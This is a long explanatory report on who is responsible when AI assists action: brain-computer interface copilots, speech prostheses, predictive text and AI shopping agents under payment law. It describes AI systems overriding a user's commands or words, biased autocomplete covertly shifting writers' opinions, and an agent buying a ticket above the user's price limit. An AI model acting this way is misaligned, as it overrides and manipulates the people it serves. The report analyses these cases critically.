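Assistance matters most to people whose commands are hard for a device to read. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a BCI that records the brain's electrical activity through a cap (electroencephalography, or EEG). The signal is weaker and noisier than one from an implant, but the user avoids surgery. A decoder translates the signal into movements of a cursor or robot arm, and an AI copilot infers the user's goal and helps them reach it.

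Four people tested the system, including a man paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. In one task, participants had to move a cursor to each of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot raised the paralysed man's hit rate 3.9-fold and the other participants' 2.1-fold, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review. An earlier abstract that the researchers published with their *Data* (2025) gave his improvement as 4.3-fold.

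In the main robot-arm task, participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed participant could not do this alone. With the copilot he finished in about six and a half minutes, and the review reports a success rate of 93% for him.

These results come from a small and selected group. The supplement to the original paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, reports that the team tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but their attempted leg movements did not change their EEG signals enough to control the device. The researchers did not look for other movements that might have worked. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and says its tasks did not simulate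 daily life.

Implants have already been used more extensively in everyday life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a paralysed man who used one at home for speech and cursor control for more than 3,800 hours, without researchers present. A better signal should reduce how much an AI copilot has to infer about what the user wants.

### How much of the movement was the user's

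In the block task, the participant chose where to take the arm but did not give a separate command to grasp. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm (one inch) of the centre of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down the block automatically. Fernández's statement that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user" is therefore a fair description of much of the task, but not all of it.

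A simpler version of the task helps to separate the user's contribution from the copilot's. In each trial, the participant had to move one block to one cross. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it, so in practice he needed its help. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without it and 63 with it.

His own contribution was necessary too. If the arm had chosen at random among four blocks and four crosses, it would have found the right pair in about 2 of 32 trials, but he succeeded in 10. The comparison is rough because some blocks were easier to reach than others, but it suggests that his signals did much to determine which pair the arm chose.

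The researchers also designed the training so that the decoder would learn attempted movements rather than eye movements. A prompt such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions on the screen, so a decoder that tracked the participant's eyes would often have been wrong. When the researchers tried to predict the prompt's position from the trained decoder's internal signals, their accuracy was not consistently above chance.

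Turning these results into percentages of responsibility would be a mistake. If neither the man nor the copilot could have completed the task alone, both caused the success, and calling it 60% his would require some way of dividing it between them.

Asking which decision led to a particular harm is more useful. If the arm squeezes too hard and breaks a cup, the machine controlled the grip. If it puts the cup on the floor because the user steered it there, she chose the location, even though the machine opened the gripper. If the arm goes to the wrong place, the cause is harder to identify, because the error may have come from the user, the decoder's reading of her signals or the copilot's guess about her goal.

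### When the inferred goal is wrong

The UCLA team recorded a few wrong guesses. In four of the paralysed participant's seven attempts at the longer block task, the arm acted only on the object it scored as his most likely goal, based on its position and the direction he was steering. Twice it reached a cross but failed to put the block down, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each mistake delayed him by about 5 to 18 seconds.

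In the longer task, the participant's mistakes did little harm because he could pick up a misplaced block and move it again. A trial of the simpler task ended as soon as the block touched the table or after 40 seconds of movement, which may help explain why his success rate there was only 31%. A user could not correct a mistake this way if an arm picked up the wrong medicine or spilled hot tea.

Resisting a machine's wrong guess can be difficult. Suppose a user pushes right at full speed towards a glass while the machine steers left at full speed towards a cup, and the machine's command has a weight a of 0.75. The weighted average moves the arm left at half speed (0.75 − 0.25). Once a passes 0.5, the user cannot cancel a full-speed command from the machine. If a rises with the machine's confidence, she has the least power to resist when that confidence is highest, whether or not the guess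 is right.

In Collier's design, the formula sets the arm's direction and the joystick sets its speed, so if the arm were moving left, pushing harder to the right would make it move left faster. She would have to let go of the joystick, but most people would push harder when a machine goes the wrong way.

A wrong guess can also reinforce itself. As the arm moves left, it gets closer to the cup, and a system that treats closeness as evidence will assign a higher probability to her wanting the cup, even though its own steering caused part of that movement. Designers can reduce this risk by making the system infer her goal from her pushes, which she controls, instead of from the arm's position.

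Even a system that infers well from a user's pushes will fail if it has no information about the object she wants. The robot arm that could not recognize its user's attempts to open a fridge had this problem. The UCLA arm had information about where to look for blocks and crosses, and the review lists unfamiliar targets and changing surroundings as topics for future research.

### Why a confession or a denial settles little

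If Ueda's participants had been driving a wheelchair instead of a cursor, and were asked after an accident at 90% automation whether they had been in control, they would probably have answered much as they would after steering alone. A user could therefore sincerely take the blame for a movement that the computer mostly controlled.

Users can also feel that a device is acting on its own when it is following their brain signals. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down and played simple tunes through a brain implant by imagining a keyboard. She said, "It felt like the keys just automatically hit themselves". The researcher who led the trial says the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it.

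If Smith had played a wrong note, she could honestly have denied playing it. Her denial would have been poor evidence about which signals caused the note, but it might have been good evidence about whether she had decided to play it, which matters more for blame. A system that acts on early signs of an intention may leave its user no time to change her mind.

Users' memories of what they wanted may also change. Matt Angle, chief executive of the BCI company Paradromics, describes AI as a dial that lets users trade agency for speed. He asks whether people will experience the machine's actions as disembodied or "begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". If they begin to feel that way, a user could confess to intending an action partly because the machine chose it.

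Berberian and colleagues note that people's judgements of agency often don't match their actual control when it is unclear who is acting. Courts are most likely to ask for such judgements in those cases. A user's account is still useful for learning what she was trying to do, what she noticed and when she became worried. Outsiders are no more reliable in judging causation, since they readily blame drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

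Drivers who no longer feel in control of a car may also act in ways that reduce their actual control over it. Wen and colleagues argue that such drivers may stop monitoring the car and rely too heavily on the automation. They cite a study in which people using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency.

### Logs and the power to veto

A log can provide some information that a user's memory cannot. Ueda's team recorded where each participant's joystick would have put the cursor and where the cursor appeared on the screen. A robot arm could similarly record the user's command, the machine's command, the value of a and the resulting movement. It should also record the probability the system assigned to each possible goal, since a wrong movement may come from a wrong guess or from clumsy steering towards the right object.

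Collier and colleagues propose tracking the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement to monitor the user's sense of agency during use. This would also help after an accident, since a 72-degree departure just before a collision would be strong evidence that the machine had redirected the arm. A departure close to zero would show that the arm went where the user pointed it, but not that she would have reached the same place without assistance.

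Investigators could then replay the user's commands with a = 0 to see what would have happened without the machine, but they should treat the result with care because people steer differently when they have help. In Ueda's recordings, the joystick's path strayed further from the target as automation increased. A replay of those commands would make the participants look clumsier than they were when steering alone. Similarly, someone resisting a machine that pulls left may push further right than she would without it.

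Logs are less informative for BCIs, because the "user's command" is already an interpretation of brain signals. If a decoder misread an attempt to move left as an attempt to move right, a log that began with the decoded command would make the error look like the user's. Keeping the raw signals would let experts check the decoder. The UCLA team has published 7.6 gigabytes of data from its study, but an ordinary user may be unable to obtain or analyse her own data. Even raw signals would not show whether a person intended a movement or only imagined it vividly.

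A log shows only what happened, so investigators also need to ask what the user could have prevented. A good test is whether the user could have vetoed the movement. For a veto to work, the user has to notice the problem in time, be physically able to give the signal, and have a device that obeys it. Letting go of Collier's joystick stops the arm, which is a simple and reliable veto for someone who can release her grip. But at the arm's top speed of 10 cm per second, a user who takes one second to notice and let go cannot prevent a collision with anything less than 10 cm away.

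Someone who controls an arm through EEG may have to send a stop command through the same unreliable channel that caused the error. A separate signal would be better, such as a blink, a sound or a switch that the person can still operate. Without one, the person may be unable to exercise their right to stop the arm.

Brain signals might eventually provide a faster veto. In unpublished work, the BCI company Synchron found it could detect a signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, says that correcting such errors automatically would speed up the device but would mean acting on the user's behalf. The device could instead pause, so that a false alarm would briefly delay the user rather than replace her choice, as a false correction would.

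A user who can stop an arm but did not start or steer it is responsible, at most, for letting it continue. Suppose the log for the spilled glass shows that the woman pushed the joystick right, the machine drove forward, and the arm hit the glass a third of a second later. She had no real chance to stop it, so the provider should answer for the movement even if she says it felt like hers. If the arm instead moved slowly towards the glass for five seconds while she watched and kept the joystick pressed, she shares responsibility for the spill, even if she never felt in control.

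## Whether predicted words are the user's own

Someone who speaks through a device cares about the words themselves, because listeners will treat them as hers, whereas someone who uses a robot arm to fetch a cup usually cares little about the path it takes. Speech prostheses, which are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice, choose words partly by prediction, as do phone keyboards and email programs. The user may therefore have to answer for a sentence that a language model helped to choose.

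### How a speech prosthesis chooses a word

T15, the man who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and made his speech unintelligible to most people. Electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. While he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which phoneme, or basic speech sound, he is attempting. A language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another, turns the phonemes into likely word sequences. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) describe a further step in which a larger language model rescores the results.

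Suppose a friend asks a user of such a device for a loan, and she tries to say "I can't lend you the money". Her brain signal favours "can't" over "can" by 0.6 to 0.4. The language model, which goes by the surrounding words, favours "can" by 0.8 to 0.2. The device multiplies the two figures for each word:

- "can": 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- "can't": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

These become 0.73 for "can" and 0.27 for "can't" when scaled to add up to 1. A device that picks the more likely word will output "can", and she will seem to have offered the loan.

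Designers can also decide how much the context counts. In the formula used by Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, the probability from context is raised to a power, α:

P(word) ∝ P(word given signal) × P(word given context)^α

When α is 0, the device uses only the brain signal and outputs "can't". Once α passes about 0.29, it outputs "can" instead. At α = 2, the probability of "can" reaches 91%, although the brain signal contains no further evidence for it.

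Choosing α for the best overall accuracy can leave a user unable to refuse anything. Suppose the signal is always this weak, so that on its own it picks the right word 60% of the time, and that users mean "can" 80% of the time. With α at 1, the device outputs "can" every time, even when the signal favours "can't". This raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, but it is now wrong whenever the user means "can't".

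### How often the words are wrong

Real implants do much better than this. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that the latest version of T15's decoder got 99.2% of the words right when he repeated sentences from a screen. It was less accurate with his own sentences. Of the 183,060 he produced at home, he rated 53.3% as completely correct straight away, corrected another 12.9%, and left 26.1% as "mostly correct". The other 7.7% were wrong. He rated strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as an error, and often ran several sentences together as one, which made an error in each more likely. The home figures also include results from older versions of the decoder.

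Some of the errors are hard for a listener to spot. T15 rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct". It is grammatical, and nothing in it shows which words he didn't mean.

Language models account for much of the accuracy of brain-to-text decoding. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), the decoder for another person with ALS got 19.7% of phonemes wrong, and the whole system got 23.8% of words wrong. Reprocessing the data with a better language model lowered the word errors to 17.4%, while the phoneme errors stayed at 19.7%. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a 2021 system whose language model cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) also attributes much of the later progress on a standard brain-to-text test to language modelling.

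The brain signal still carries a lot of information by itself. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, decoded a participant's attempted speech without an external language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. The most common mistakes were in placing the breaks between words.

A language model contributes most to speech decoding when the brain signal is weakest. Maghsoudi and Kankanala (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, found that the model helped more with imagined speech than with heard speech, and that the best setting for imagined speech gave it more weight. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, describe a trade-off between making output fluent and keeping it faithful to the brain signal. As the signal gets worse, a listener may hear equally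 fluent sentences that come less from the speaker.

Having a device flag the words it predicts with low confidence is a useful safeguard, but it could miss some of the worst mistakes. Zhang and Liu used recordings from 27 people listening to English speech and had a decoder pick out which of 1,464 audio segments each person was hearing. Adding context raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence by the gap between the two highest scores. A large gap meant that context had probably fixed the error if the right segment had ranked second or third before context was added, but it made a fix less likely if the segment had ranked between 21st and 50th.

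These participants were listening rather than trying to speak, so the evidence is indirect. But *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports a similar problem in brain-to-text systems, whose decoders often assign high confidence to wrong output. A different training method made their confidence more reliable without reducing accuracy.

### Maslen and Rainey on control

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) distinguish two ways a speech prosthesis can be accurate. It is technically accurate if each stage, from the recording to the synthetic sound, faithfully represents the one before, and semantically accurate if the output matches what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy doesn't guarantee semantic accuracy, because a language model adds information that was never in the signal. In the loan example, every part of the device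 may have worked as designed.

Semantic accuracy is also hard to judge because people often start speaking without a finished sentence in mind. Maslen and Rainey call such unfinished intentions "hazy". A woman may know that she wants to agree with a friend but choose her words only as she says them. If the device produces "absolutely", she has no earlier sentence to compare it with. A prediction can still be inaccurate when the intention is hazy. The woman in the loan example may not have settled on her wording, but she had decided to refuse, so "can" is wrong.

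Intentions about movement tend to be clearer than intentions about speech. A wheelchair user who wants to cross a room can tell whether she got there. Choosing the goal is what matters to her, and she may be glad to leave the exact path to the chair. A speaker can't separate the goal from the process so easily, because she usually has to form a sentence in order to specify it. The wording may also matter more to her than the practical result. Few people would want a device to choose for them between "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry you feel that way", even though both are apologies of a sort.

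Maslen and Rainey conclude that a speech prosthesis should give up some speed so that its user can steer the words as they emerge. It also needs a reliable signal to start speaking and a way to stop partway through. They thought people sending text messages had an advantage, because a texter sees a draft and then has to press "send". The prostheses they had in mind would speak continuously, with no draft.

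T15's device is closer to texting than to what they imagined. The words appear on a screen, and he can choose whether to have a finished sentence read aloud. But fixing the draft is slow. Peracha and colleagues report that T15 spent an average of 62 seconds on each correction with the latest version of the correction screen, and that he then rated 59% of the sentences as fully correct. He produced about 410 sentences per day of use, and nearly half were not right at first. Correcting all of those would have taken him more than three hours a day.

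Even his corrections rely partly on prediction. The screen offers alternative sentences and words from language models, and he can type the right word himself if it isn't among them. When he typed corrections with the on-screen keyboard, he ended up with a fully correct sentence 76% of the time.

### Ownership and responsibility

Control matters to a speaker largely because it helps her produce words she can stand behind. On Maslen and Rainey's account, a user owns an utterance if, on reflection and knowing that the device helped shape it, she would endorse it as fitting her character, values and beliefs. If it doesn't fit them, she can still own it by giving other reasons for endorsing it.

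Ownership in this sense doesn't require an exact match with what the user meant to say. For example, a listener sometimes finishes a friend's sentence so well that the friend says "you took the words out of my mouth". An exact match also isn't enough, because a device could perfectly decode an intrusive thought that its user rejects.

Responsibility depends on other things, chiefly how much control she had and what she could foresee. A user who knows that her device sometimes makes mistakes may be responsible for letting it speak at a delicate moment, even if she rejects what it said. Maslen and Rainey would blame her for producing the utterance but not for its content. Their account gives different answers to the two questions in cases such as these:

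| What happens | Does she own the words? | Is she responsible for their being spoken? |
|---|---|---|
| The device finishes her sentence with a phrase she is happy with | Yes | Yes |
| The device adds an insult, and she plays the sentence aloud without reading it | No | Yes, because she could have checked |
| The device unexpectedly speaks a passing hostile thought | No | No |
| The device unexpectedly speaks a sincere opinion she meant to keep private | Yes | No |

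The account works well for insults. An insult hurts mainly because it expresses contempt. If the device supplied the word and the user feels no contempt, she may owe an apology for carelessness, but the listener has no reason to think she despises him. How careless she was depends on the stakes. Corrections take so long that nobody could expect T15 to correct every mistake in a remark about the air conditioning, but it would be reasonable to expect a user to read a sentence before playing it to a grieving friend.

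T15's interface has an optional filter that censors adult language. The filter might catch an insult the device added, but it would also block one he chose, so it matters that he can turn it off.

Promises are harder for the account to handle. Suppose the woman who meant to refuse the loan is known for her generosity. "I can lend you the money" fits her character and resembles things she has often said. Maslen and Rainey write that speech is a person's own if it "simply reflects character", which suggests that these words are hers. But a generous person can decide to refuse a loan, as she had, and a promise, like consent, depends on what the person has decided.

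They partly anticipate this problem by saying that important decisions may call for a stricter check of the user's wishes, but they should go further. Whether words fit the user's character is a reasonable test for small talk and habitual phrases, but promises, refusals and consent should also require evidence that the user made the decision. If she corrects "can" to "can't" straight away, she owes her friend an explanation but not a loan. If she notices the mistake and lets him rely on it, she has misled him, whichever component chose the word.

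Practice with a device can also make it less clear whether the words are the user's own. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* (2023) points out that these devices handle some inputs better than others and that people learn to use them skillfully over time. A user might learn to say "fine" instead of "I'd rather not, but I will" because the device decodes it more reliably. The output would accurately reflect her choice, but she would have made that choice partly for reasons unrelated to what she wanted to say.

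### Keeping inner speech private

A device that speaks a user's private thought takes away her control over whether to speak. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested how likely this is in four people with implants, including T15. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the activity that attempted speech produced in the same brain areas. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode some inner speech with better than chance accuracy.

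Three participants also used inner speech deliberately, because it takes less effort than trying to move the mouth. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the system got 26% to 54% wrong.

The researchers also looked for thoughts that they hadn't asked participants to put into words. They had two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the person were counting silently. When the researchers asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. These implants can therefore pick up fragments of private speech, but they can't yet transcribe a train of thought.

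Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For devices that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This prevented most unintended output and left the decoding of attempted speech about as accurate as before, though they tested it only on recordings. For devices that decode inner speech, they added an unlocking phrase, which the user has to say silently before the system will decode anything else. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the phrase, or its absence, in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). With so few trials, the true accuracy could be as low as 93%.

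An unlocking phrase works like the start signal that Maslen and Rainey recommend. It helps the user control whether the device speaks. But once she has unlocked it, the language model still helps choose the words, and a stray thought could get through. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) therefore recommends confirmation and veto controls as well as ways to start and stop.

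Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can also falsely activate a BCI. For one of Kunz's participants, a classifier was 92% accurate at identifying which of seven words she was hearing, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. However, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reports that T15's system rarely detected speech when he wasn't trying to talk. If a device did respond to a visitor's words, it could attribute the visitor's opinion to its user.

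### Suggestions that change what people think

Several experiments suggest that predictive text can change a writer's opinion, even though she seems to be in charge because she can read and reject each suggestion. Being able to reject suggestions protects her if she already knows what she wants to say.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's position affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards found that it had shifted the writers' own opinions too.

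Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this with two experiments involving 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Those who saw biased suggestions moved about half a point towards the AI's view on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants were unaware of the bias. The researchers tried warning people before or after they wrote, but co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

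Biased suggestions may change people's opinions because those who accept a suggestion end up writing the opinion themselves, and stating a view can lead a person to adopt it. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* supports this explanation, reporting that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. But writing the opinion can't be the whole cause, because the suggestions influenced even people who ignored them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

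*Reactive Writers* (2026) points to another cause, based on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the effort that would otherwise have gone into thinking of ideas. Writers often saw a suggestion before they had worked out their own view, and then developed the suggested idea. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

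The two experiments on biased suggestions used deliberately slanted assistants and measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show how strongly an ordinary keyboard influences people or how long the change in opinion lasts. They also studied typing, whereas a prosthesis that favors common phrases doesn't promote a position on an issue such as the death penalty. However, email programs now offer to write whole messages, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* points out, and a whole message gives the software far more room to introduce an idea than a single suggested word does.

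### What approval shows after a suggestion

Providers may point to a user's approval as proof that their system guessed correctly. Approval is weaker evidence if the guess helped to form the wish. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 people already favour a policy when their email program suggests a sentence supporting it. The suggestion persuades ten more, and all 60 supporters sincerely accept the sentence. Counting acceptances would suggest 60 correct guesses, but ten of those people favour the policy only because of the suggestion.

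People can still consent to something after a friend has changed their mind about it, so the ten acceptances aren't worthless. But a person usually knows when a friend is arguing for something and can allow for the friend's motives. Participants in these experiments mostly didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't protect them. If a shopping agent's suggestion makes a user want a particular lamp, her approval still authorizes the purchase, but it is poor evidence that she wanted the lamp beforehand, and poorer still if the provider earns a commission on it.

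Approvals can also affect later predictions. T15's decoder trains on sentences he has marked as correct, and his strict ratings help it learn what he actually says. A more tired or easygoing user might accept near misses, and the decoder would then learn to produce more of them. Maslen and Rainey suggest that having written and endorsed similar things before can be enough to make a predicted phrase the user's own, but this is reasonable only if the earlier endorsements were careful.

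### Credit and blame for assisted text

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants. Participants tended not to consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had generated for them, but they also refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalizing the AI's writing style did not remove the mismatch between felt and declared authorship. A sender's name on a message is therefore weak evidence that they feel the words are their own.

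Readers may also get the wrong idea of a person from text that the person has approved. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers answered questions about their political opinions and wrote a paragraph about those opinions. An AI then wrote another paragraph from their answers, which they edited until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the paragraphs on 29 points. The study treats systematic differences between the ratings of a writer's two paragraphs as distortions. The writers' approval of the edited version did not ensure that readers would see them accurately.

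*AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) compared successful and unsuccessful conversations in an ordinary messaging app and in one with AI-generated suggested replies. The suggested replies increased trust between the people talking. Participants treated the AI as an agent only when the conversation failed, and then they assigned some of the responsibility to it and less to the other person. The title compares the AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

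In the driving experiments, by contrast, people blamed a human driver more than the machine when both made mistakes. The difference may arise because a driver is supposed to supervise a car, while someone receiving a message can't tell how closely the sender read it.

Dismissing unwelcome remarks as decoding errors could harm a person who depends on a speech prosthesis. If her family can excuse an insult this way, they can also dismiss her refusal of treatment. Listeners who doubt an important sentence should ask her to confirm it, whether or not they like what it says. Otherwise they will mainly question the things they don't want to hear.

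### Finding out what one means by saying it

Ordinary speakers also find out what they mean as they speak. They surprise themselves with a phrase, or hear themselves make an argument and realize they don't believe it. Critics may ask why it matters that a language model supplied some of the words if a sentence can belong to someone who didn't plan it.

Maslen and Rainey accept the premise and warn against holding prostheses to a higher standard than natural speech. They answer that a speaker who learns her opinion by listening to herself relies on the words having come from her. With a prosthesis, some of the words may have come from a model's estimate of what people usually say. She could easily mistake these for her own opinion because she experiences the speech as hers. T15's device can read his sentences aloud in a synthetic version of the voice he had before his illness.

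When a friend finishes a user's sentence, the friend also supplies words the user hadn't chosen, but she hears them in the friend's voice, so she knows which words to question and can say "no, that's not it". A prosthesis mixes its predicted words with hers, so she may have to question all of them or none.

The objection does show that the origin of words is not enough to determine whose they are. People propose marriage with song lyrics and send condolences in the words of a greeting card, and the sentiments are still their own. They know the words came from someone else and could have chosen different ones. A prosthesis can come closer to offering that choice by showing its user when a prediction has overridden her signal.

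A device might do this by keeping separate scores from the brain signal and from context, as Zhang and Liu recommend, as well as the combined score. In the loan example, the combined score of 0.73 for "can" hides the disagreement between the two sources. With both scores, the device could show "can" and "can't" on the screen and ask which she meant. To save her time, it could ask only about words that reverse the meaning of a sentence, or when she is making a promise or a medical decision.

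Her answer should not go through the decoder that caused the doubt. T15 usually rates his sentences by looking at a button for up to a second, and he told the researchers that he selected the wrong button less than 1% of the time. If he confirmed a refusal this way, his listeners would have much better evidence that it was his than they would from the decoded sentence alone.

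## Who pays when a shopping agent guesses wrong

Payment rules determine who loses the money when an agent buys the wrong thing. Most of these rules predate AI shopping agents, and the outcome can depend more on which card the agent used than on how badly it guessed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book her a flight for under $400. Her recent trips were all non-stop, so the agent infers that she would rather pay more than change planes, and it buys a non-refundable, non-stop ticket for $520. But she would gladly have changed planes. The mistake costs her at least $120 if she takes the flight and $520 if she doesn't.

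### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The detailed rules are in Regulation E, which comes from a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

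- a person other than the consumer initiated it
- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that consumers have strong protection against unauthorized transfers. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, unless she waits more than 60 days after her bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer. She can then lose any amount taken after the 60 days. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits.

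This protection will usually not cover an agent's purchase. The definition excludes transfers made by a person who got the card, code or other means of access from the consumer, until she tells her bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under an official comment, the exclusion covers a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and the consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers.

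If the same rule applies to the agent, the user loses the full $520, even though she gave it a clear price limit. If she had instead written her PIN on her card and a thief had used it to buy the same ticket, she would have lost at most $50, as long as she reported the theft promptly.

The rule makes more sense for a co-worker than for a shopping agent. The bank can't know what the consumer told the co-worker, and she can ask him to pay her back, which she can't do with software.

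### Whether the agent is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. Software is neither, but the company that provides it is an organization. So the user's legal position depends on who a court thinks initiated the payment.

| Who initiated the payment | Is it unauthorized? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| The user, with the agent as her tool | No, because no other person initiated it | $520 |
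| The provider, with a card or login she gave it | No, because she supplied the means of access | $520 |
| The provider, with access she did not supply | Possibly, if it lacked authority to spend $520 and she received no benefit | Nothing, if she reports it in time |

A court might treat the agent as the user's tool if it extended the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's Assistant to payments. The user could reply that the exclusion for cards given to another person doesn't apply, because she gave hers to software. But the protection only covers transfers initiated by a person other than the consumer, so arguing that software isn't a person would defeat her claim.

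The reading that helps her is harder to establish. Some payment systems now give an agent a token, a substitute credential that hides the card number. Her lawyer could argue that a card network supplied the token, so she never gave the provider access. However, the regulation counts any "means of access" to the account, and she would normally have enrolled the card herself.

She would also have to show that she received no benefit, but a valid plane ticket has value. Courts may interpret benefit broadly. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, cites a Connecticut case in which a credit cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorized use.

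Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls it largely settled that users who hand over their credentials are responsible to their bank for how those credentials are used, whether by a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it uncertain how the law applies to AI agents, and Lande (2026) warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase banks' liability. Goodwin's view fits the law's wording better for most agents, because the two most likely readings both leave the user with the loss.

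### Credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes no more than $50 for unauthorized use, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. But a purchase counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Because apparent authority is enough, an agent's purchase can count as authorized even if it exceeds a limit the user set privately.

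Regulation Z has a comment like the one in Regulation E. A cardholder who lets someone use her card is liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she notifies the card issuer. The $50 cap is therefore unlikely to help the user who wanted a $400 flight.

She has a better chance if she disputes the purchase itself. As Goodwin explains, the Truth in Lending Act lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, says in its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that she has 60 days from the first statement showing the error to send notice. The card issuer then has up to two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute.

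The airline supplied the ticket that the agent ordered, so she would have to argue that she never accepted it. That argument is much stronger if she objects on the day of the purchase than if she takes the flight first, because flying could amount to ratifying the purchase.

If she wins, the issuer credits her account and normally recovers the money from the airline through a chargeback. The airline then loses $520 because of a limit it couldn't see. Goodwin warns that some customers will present "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". Merchants with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose their ability to take cards. Large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the company behind the agent, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power.

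If credit card users have a claim against the merchant, other than a tort claim, they can also raise it against the card issuer. Debit card users don't have this right. Credit card users generally have to try to settle with the merchant first, and the purchase has to exceed $50 and take place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. The right is of little use here because the airline did what it agreed to do.

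The same wrong guess could therefore cost her $520 on a debit card and nothing on a credit card. She may have saved one of those cards to her account years earlier, without AI agents in mind, or an agent might choose the payment method for her. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to seek lower costs by using new payment systems, such as those based on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. If neither regulation covers such a payment, she could save a few dollars in fees but unknowingly lose protections.

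### Payment rules in the UK and the EU

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, as Chargeflow summarizes them, a payment is authorized if the payer agreed to it in the way she and her payment provider had arranged, even if someone else started it for her. If a payment is unauthorized, the provider, usually her bank, normally bears the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

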